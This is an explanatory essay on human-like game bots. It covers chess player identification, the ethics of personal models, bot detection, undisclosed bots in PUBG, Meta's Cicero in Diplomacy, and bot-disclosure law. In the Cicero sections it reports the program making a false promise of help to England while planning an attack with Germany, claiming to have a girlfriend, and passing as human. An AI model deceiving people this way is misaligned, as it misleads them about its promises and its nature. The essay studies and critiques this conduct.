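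This is weak evidence that the models captured style. The measure compares overall proportions, so a model can score well by making the right kinds of move in the wrong positions. The two most similar grandmasters in the study also differed by 0.101, so the best models were on average no closer to their targets than these two players were to each other. The large fall in accuracy is another reason for doubt, because Jacob and colleagues' searches had changed Maia's accuracy by only a few points. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search and the sorting method may have smoothed out differences without capturing style.

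### Identifying a player from the moves

Stylometry means identifying people from their style, as when scholars work out who wrote an anonymous text. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* showed that personal models can do this for chess. The researchers ran 400 models, one for each player, on 100 games by one of those players. The most accurate model was that player's own 98% of the time. This fell to 95% without the first ten half-moves of each game, and to 55% without the first 30.

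A model that is only slightly better at predicting its own player can identify that player because its advantage adds up over many games. Suppose the right model matches 55% of the player's moves and each of the others matches 50%. In one game of 30 moves, the expected difference is only 1.5 moves, which is easily lost in random variation. Over 100 games, the right model matches about 1,650 moves and each of the others about 1,500. If the counts vary independently, the difference between the right model's count and another's has a standard deviation of about 39, so the expected lead of 150 is nearly four standard deviations. The right model would then beat all 399 others about 98% of the time.

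The researchers could identify players from their mistakes alone. Accuracy was 98.9% when they used only moves that lowered the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They correctly identified only two or three more players this way than with all the moves, but they used about a third as many moves.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network specifically to identify players, using a method from voice recognition. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training moves the lists for one player's games closer together and those for different players further apart. To identify someone, the system averages the lists for 100 of their games and finds the candidate whose 100 reference games have the closest average.

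| Candidates | Part of the game used | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 active players | Whole game | 98% |
| The same players | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 high-ranking players | From move 15 | 31% |

Openings are especially useful for identifying a player, since many players repeat theirs from game to game. A simple comparison of five opening moves per game identified 93% of the active players. The network was equally accurate for people whose games it had not seen in training, so it can identify new players without retraining.

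Tang and colleagues identified players from even less play. Given about 20 games, their prototype-matching network picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, although it had already trained on many other games by those players.

In all these tests, the right player was among the candidates. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous account would not have that guarantee, and the closest match could be the wrong person.

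Identifying a player is also much easier than imitating one. A personal model can identify its player just by predicting that player's moves better than the other models do, so near-perfect identification isn't evidence that the model is a near-perfect copy. Even the models trained on 40,000 games missed 42% of moves.

### The ethics of copying a person

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) considers models that learn from one person's behaviour and act as that person would in new situations. The ethical problems depend on who builds the model, who uses it and who interacts with it.

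People can also train models to copy their own play. A chess coach could let many pupils play such a model at once and charge less than for a game in person. Consent is not a problem, since the coach chose to be copied, but pupils have an interest in knowing whether they are playing the coach or the model. The coach's reputation also depends on what the model does, and a bad habit in the model's play could spread to thousands of pupils.

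An opponent preparing for a match could practise against the model for days, take back moves to try others, or use a strong engine to look for its weaknesses. Chess players already study each other's published games, but a model would greatly reduce the skill and time this takes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues see a threat to fair competition if only some players have such models. They add that nobody knows whether practising against a model works better than ordinary preparation. Personal models still predict many moves wrongly, so a weakness found in the model may not exist in the player.

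Others could use a copy in place of the person. The organiser of an online tournament might enter a model of Magnus Carlsen when Carlsen is unavailable. Chess champions have earned up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and cheap copies could reduce what people will pay champions to play. An impersonator would also hide the substitution. For example, a scammer could pose as someone the victim trusts throughout a long conversation.

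A model of one player raises a question of consent even if it is trained only on public data. Lichess players know that others can look up their games, but they may not expect anyone to build a model that opponents can test without limit. *Mimetic Models* argues that such a model may reveal patterns that people could not find in the records. People are also normally protected because anyone getting to know them usually has to reveal something in return, and a failed approach has consequences. A copy removes that protection, since someone can try again as often as they like without the real person knowing.

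Stylometry threatens a player's privacy even if nobody builds a copy, because it could link the player's main account to a second one used to try out new ideas anonymously. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* warns that people with little power often benefit most from anonymity, and that similar methods could work on more sensitive records, such as driving or phone location data. Removing names from the training data protects players only partly, because a good copy's behaviour may reveal whom it imitates.

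A more accurate copy of a player can do more harm to that player's reputation. If a crude copy of a champion plays a terrible move, spectators will blame the program, but if they know the copy is accurate, they may think the champion would have played the same move.

### Training a network to detect bots

A program can learn to tell machine play from human play using thousands of recorded games, whereas the human judges in the BotPrize contests relied on what they noticed during a match. Świechowski and Ślęzak tested this in Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a game in which two players take turns commanding up to four soldiers each. The bots, which had not learned from human play, used hand-written rules to give each soldier an order and a tree search to carry it out.

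The detector was a neural network that received up to 250 successive states of a match. One part processed maps of obstacles, soldiers and their health, and another processed statistics such as damage dealt, grenades used and damage to the player's own side. Damage to the player's own side could help identify bots, because the researchers had seen a bot win by shooting through its own soldier, which people rarely do.

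Of the 93,195 matches in the data, 89,667 were between two bots. People controlled fewer than 3% of the sides, so a detector that called everyone a bot would be right more than 97% of the time. Świechowski and Ślęzak therefore used the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. They averaged it over the two classes, people and bots, so that calling everyone a bot would score about 0.49 out of 1. Their network scored 0.92. It recognised 81% of the people, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human.

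An earlier model that used 20 summary statistics per match had scored 0.58. It had learned from only 800 matches, so the improvement may come as much from the additional data as from the new network. The statistics were far more useful than the maps, as a network with only the statistics scored 0.88 and one with only the maps scored 0.59.

Świechowski and Ślęzak hypothesise that the harder it is to build human-like bots for a game, the easier it is to tell bots from people. This is plausible because a complex game requires a bot to imitate more kinds of behaviour and gives a detector more to examine. Results from one game and one kind of bot cannot confirm it. A proper test would compare several games, with similar effort put into each game's bots and detectors, and would include bots trained on human play.

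Online chess sites look for players who secretly use an engine, and moves that a person would be unlikely to find can give them away. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* acknowledges that a bot that imitates a person could weaken this evidence, although a cheat would get worse moves from it than from an ordinary engine. If sites responded by accepting weaker evidence, they would also accuse more honest players.

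### Bots in data meant to be human

Undetected bots also affect research, because developers of human-like agents assume that people played the games in their training data. Carlson checked this for Matilda by looking up the status of every named account in data from rated Lichess games. Lichess had labelled 1,127 of these accounts as bots and flagged 1,777 for breaking its rules, which Carlson treats as cheating. The shares below varied between the sets of games Carlson collected.

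| Rating | Share of unfiltered data from bot or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 1000–2500 | Almost none |
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
| Above 3000 | 76–98% |

Carlson removed the bots and flagged players, which left only 154 of the 532 accounts rated above 3000. Few people are that strong, while engines reach such ratings easily and can play nonstop.

A clone trained on the unfiltered games would learn mostly from engines. Suppose that engines supply 80% of the moves and choose the best move 90% of the time, while people choose it 60% of the time. The clone would learn a probability of

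0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

for the best move, far above the human 0.6. Testing it on other games from the same source would not expose the error. The table gives the log loss for predicting whether a player chooses the best move.

| Model's probability for the best move | Log loss on unfiltered games | Log loss on human games only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, learned from the mixture | 0.44 | 0.84 |
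| 0.60, the true human rate | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A test set that still contains bot games favours a model that plays like an engine over one that plays like a person. Any result about human players rated above roughly 2800 therefore depends on whether the researchers removed bots from both the training and the test data. The problem would also affect an agent with a KL penalty for departing from a clone trained on unfiltered data, because the penalty would pull the agent towards engine play while its designers believed they were keeping it close to human play.

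Results for club players are much safer, since Carlson found almost no bot or flagged accounts among them. But this kind of filtering removes only accounts that Lichess has already labelled as bots or flagged. An undetected engine that plays like a club player would stay in the data, and later models would learn from its moves as if they were human.

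## Bots that players are not told about

Unlabelled bots affect the people who play against them and the researchers who collect records of those games. Some developers add such bots on purpose. In the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players fight on one map until a single player or team is left. Beginners often lost early to experienced opponents and gave up, so in 2020 the developers began adding bots to some matches. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), players knew that these matches included bots but could not tell which opponents were bots.

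*Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, examines how the bots affected the game. It describes them as deliberately less skilled than people and hard to distinguish from them. The University of Florida, where two of the researchers work, calls them slightly worse than the average player, but the study's own measurements suggest a larger gap. The bots eliminated opponents from an average of 2.7 metres away, and 92.5% of the players in the sample averaged a longer distance, according to the *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"*

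### What PUBG's players gained

Yang and colleagues followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, if players who met bots went from four games a week to six, while players who met only people went from four to five, the estimated effect of the bots would be one extra game a week, not two.

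Players who met bots played 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time playing each week, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). They also played 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time with them. The effects were larger for novices, but skilled players also played more.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the calculation. The percentages come from a model that uses logarithms, and according to the appendices, such percentages are unreliable when many players go from no games to some. Another standard model gave a 78% increase in games. A version without logarithms gave an increase of 0.25 games a week, or one extra game every four weeks.

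It is also uncertain how much of the increase the bots caused. Players can meet a bot only in a week when they play, so activity is bound to look high in the week of first contact. The share of games that players spent with friends rose by about 33 percentage points that week, then stayed 8–11 points higher for the next eight weeks. The lasting rise is better evidence of an effect, especially because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. But the comparison group may include people who never met a bot because they quit the game before the bots arrived. If there are many such people, the study overstates the bots' effect. The researchers got similar results when they compared only players with similar records, but this can't correct for differences that the records don't show.

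Yang and colleagues think the bots worked by making players more confident. Because the bots seemed human, players could take a win as a sign that they were improving. Yang told George Mason University that a win might feel less valuable if the opponent were obviously artificial. Part of the benefit may therefore depend on players mistaking bots for people. The game let players believe they had beaten more people than they had, although it did not hide that it used bots.

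The study does not show that the benefit requires this belief, because it did not compare unlabelled bots with labelled ones. Some of the ten players the researchers interviewed enjoyed matches with bots because they expected weaker opposition. One liked to "score easy kills" after a run of defeats. In the main data, the researchers inferred confidence from the distance at which players eliminated opponents, which could also increase because bots are easier to hit.

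### Krafton's aims

Krafton now wants its AI characters to be human-like without being too strong. Sung Jun-sik, who leads a Krafton research team on AI for games, said in July 2026 that players dislike bots that play too well (Kwak Min-gu, 2026, *Krafton: "Players dislike AI bots that are too good"*, in Korean). Sung's team is developing versions that range from one that merely fills an empty place to one that plays as well as a person. The team wants to build a character that people would want as a partner rather than one that beats them.

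Sung was describing PUBG Ally, which Krafton openly presents as an AI. TechRadar (2026) reported that players could try it in a public test in June 2026, with a teammate called Ella. The AI and Games Conference's outline of a talk by a Krafton developer, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), describes a teammate that speaks and coordinates with players during a match. A company can therefore aim for human-like play without hiding that the player is a bot.

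### How Cicero negotiated

Meta's program Cicero had to win people's trust in conversation. In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before they submit their orders, and nothing binds them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a language model with a search anchored to human play, similar to the one in Diplodocus. On each turn, Cicero worked as follows:

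1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and from its conversations with them.
2. It chose its own orders as a response to those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what people would do.
3. For each conversation, it selected an "intent". This consisted of its own planned orders and the orders it would most like the other player to give, chosen from those the other player was reasonably likely to accept.
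4. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent.
5. Filters discarded messages that seemed nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would probably harm Cicero's position.

Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and submitted its latest orders at the end of the turn.

The language model had to learn how messages relate to orders. The researchers had nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games, but players sometimes lie or change their minds, so their final orders do not always match what they wrote. The researchers therefore trained another model, using situations in which players appeared honest, to estimate which orders each message implied. The language model then learned to write messages from those estimates. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged that 93% of the resulting messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that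 was given the board but not the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

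### What Cicero's opponents knew

The website had a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players. The researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that one of the players in their games was a program. No player wrote anything during the games to suggest they had realised, although one later mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts.

The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) give two reasons for not telling players about Cicero. The researchers wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they thought that telling players would make the test of its skill unfair. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to find the bot so they could attack it. After the league games, the researchers told all participants about Cicero, asked for permission to publish their conversations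 and offered them a way to contact the team.

Cicero would have been poorly tested if it had been fully labelled as a bot, but the researchers could have warned players that one of them was a bot without saying which, as in the Diplodocus tournament. The warning would have made it harder to test whether unsuspecting people took Cicero for human, but would have given players a chance to decline.

### False promises and an invented girlfriend

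Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception* after examining records of its games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded it. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero had not simply changed its plan, because it made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

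Cicero's design may explain how this happened without any instruction to deceive. The search chose Cicero's intended orders only for the current turn. A model that imitated people supplied the intents for later turns, so a promise about the future could reflect what a human player might say rather than what Cicero would do. The filter for harmful messages may also have contributed. In some situations, it compared eight possible messages by how the recipient would probably respond and discarded the three that were worst for Cicero. The designers added this filter to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks, but it did not check whether messages were true.

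Cicero also wrote as if it had a human life. After a technical fault kept it out of a game for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model tended to invent personal details because people often chat about their lives in the games it learned from. The designers knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases that often appeared in such messages, including "timezone" and "internet", but the reply about the girlfriend got through.

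### Cicero against players who knew about it

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later tested Cicero with people who knew they would face a program (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 games, but this overstates its advantage because its copies held 59% of the places and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong.

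The researchers used a program to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged a broken promise in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of these flags were correct, and the program could not recognise false promises of an alliance, so it would miss some of the behaviour that Park and colleagues describe. The results still suggest that Cicero broke specific promises no more often than people did.

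People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also admitted to lying in 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero (5.3%) and in 45 of their 2,276 messages to people (2.0%). If the players in the 2022 league had known about Cicero, they might have treated it the same way.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know that such programs exist. By the end of a game, the players' guesses had an average F-score of 0.81. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so a player who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8 on F1, the usual version of this measure. The result is therefore weak evidence that players could tell Cicero from a person.

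### Three sources of false beliefs

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. The definition covers several ways players can form false beliefs about a bot, and each needs a different remedy.

Deception by design occurs when developers build a bot so that people will mistake it for a human player. PUBG's developers, for example, made its bots hard to distinguish from people. Developers can avoid the deception by dropping the disguise or telling players about it. A disguise does not deceive people who know about it, such as the judges in a bot Turing test, who know that some of their opponents are bots.

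Players are deceived by omission when they reasonably assume that they are playing with other people and nobody corrects them. Cicero's league opponents had little reason to suspect that a program was in their own game, despite the website's general notice. The organisers could have corrected this belief with one sentence before the game, without changing Cicero.

The girlfriend message was a by-product of copying human speech. "I was on the phone" is often true when a person writes it, but it is false when a program has learned to give the same reply. One such message is hardly systematic, so it may not meet Park and colleagues' definition, but the other player could still have believed it. Telling players that Cicero is a program would make it easier for them to recognize the message as false. To prevent such messages, the designers would have to filter out claims about a human life or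 train the model not to make them.

Cicero's false promises may have come partly from copying human negotiators and partly from choosing messages that helped Cicero win, so they do not clearly belong to any of these groups. Labelling Cicero as a bot would not have shown England's player that the promise was false.

### When disclosure reduces cooperation

Disclosure can also make a bot less effective. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

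The researchers had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot, and the researchers told about half of each group the opposite. The bot, which did not imitate people, used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional defections and punished repeated ones.

Across true and false descriptions of their partners, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with other people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot. A bot did better than a real person when people took it for human, but lost this advantage when they knew it was a bot. The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, even when the partner had cooperated from the start.

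The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who were told only that it was a bot.

This is a hard case for disclosure because the deceived players could benefit too. Participants who cooperated more tended to earn more. A bot cannot ask someone for permission to pose as a person, since asking would reveal that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people could agree in advance to a general policy allowing this in certain situations. They compare it with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that judges cannot discriminate, although they consider hidden bots harder to justify. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), preferred that people have a right to know they are dealing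 with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

### Later experiments

More recent experiments suggest that the drop in cooperation after disclosure depends on how the bot behaves and whether it can talk, though none exactly repeats the 2019 experiment. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested language models with 1,152 people, who exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. In the main experiment, everyone knew whether their partners were people or machines. People cooperated about as much with "fair" agents, which balanced their own interests with the common good, as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always tried to help. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, so this result does not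 show that the most honest agent gets the most cooperation.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated games with GPT-5.2 or with another person. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with chat before each series of rounds, and 85% with chat before every round. With chat before every round, they cooperated about eight points more with the model than with a person, though the difference was only marginally significant. The model nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so this comparison combines the effect of knowing that the partner is an AI with the effect of having an unusually cooperative partner. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether disclosure would have reduced cooperation when players could not chat.

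Two other studies found little effect from labels. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but describing a partner as human or AI did not. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports an additional experiment with 128 people in which labelling each bot made no significant difference to the group's wealth or satisfaction. With some generous bots, average wealth was 248 when the bots had labels and 228 when they did not, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

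### What the law requires

Park and colleagues called in 2023 for "bot-or-not" laws that would require companies to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now contains a rule of this kind. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the article, and the Commission began consulting on them in September 2025.

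Article 50 has no general exception for games, but it does not cover every bot. The Act's definition of an AI system includes programs that learn from data, such as behavioural clones, but is not meant to include programs that only follow rules written by people. A commercial version of Cicero would almost certainly fall under the article because it converses with players. A learned bot in a shooter probably would too, though fighting someone is less obviously a form of interaction than talking to them. The article does not specify whether a notice that a match contains bots is enough or whether players must be able to identify each one. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use only for scientific research, which might cover an experiment like Cicero's.

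California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity if they intend to deceive that person about the content of a message to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. People who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law would probably not apply to an ordinary opponent in a match, but it might apply to a bot that posed as a fellow player and recommended items to buy. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, excludes video game bots that can discuss only the game.

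### Labels, notices and human-only modes

Labelling every bot gives players the most information, but it can change how they play. In a shooter, players could hunt the labelled bots for easy points or ignore them and concentrate on people. In Diplomacy, they could agree to attack the bot first. Labels might also reduce the confidence that beginners gain from winning, although the PUBG study did not test this.

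A notice that some opponents are bots avoids these problems and lets people decide whether to join. It resembles the general consent that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues propose, because players accept in advance that they will not know which opponents are bots. But players can still misjudge their own skill. Suppose that half of the opponents in a match are bots and that a player is three times as likely to eliminate a given bot as a given person. A player who eliminates eight opponents might assume that four were people, when on average only two would be. The notice should state roughly how many bots there are and how strong they are. PUBG's match records also let players identify the bots afterwards, which corrects the misjudgment without affecting the match.

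PUBG offers human-only modes, which give players an alternative to matches with bots. These modes work best for people who want to measure themselves against other people. Beginners benefit less, because they would meet the strong opponents that the bots were supposed to protect them from. In a less popular game, splitting players between modes could also leave too few people for a match. Players have a reason to choose a human-only mode only if they know that the ordinary mode contains bots.

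For a shooter, a specific notice combined with match records and a human-only mode seems better than a label on every bot. The case for individual labels is stronger when a bot negotiates or makes friends with players, because they may confide in it or rely on its promises, believing it is a person. Wongkamjan and colleagues' results suggest that players would distrust a labelled bot more and lie to it more. A developer who wants to avoid this could recruit only players who agree to face an unidentified bot, as the Diplodocus tournament did.
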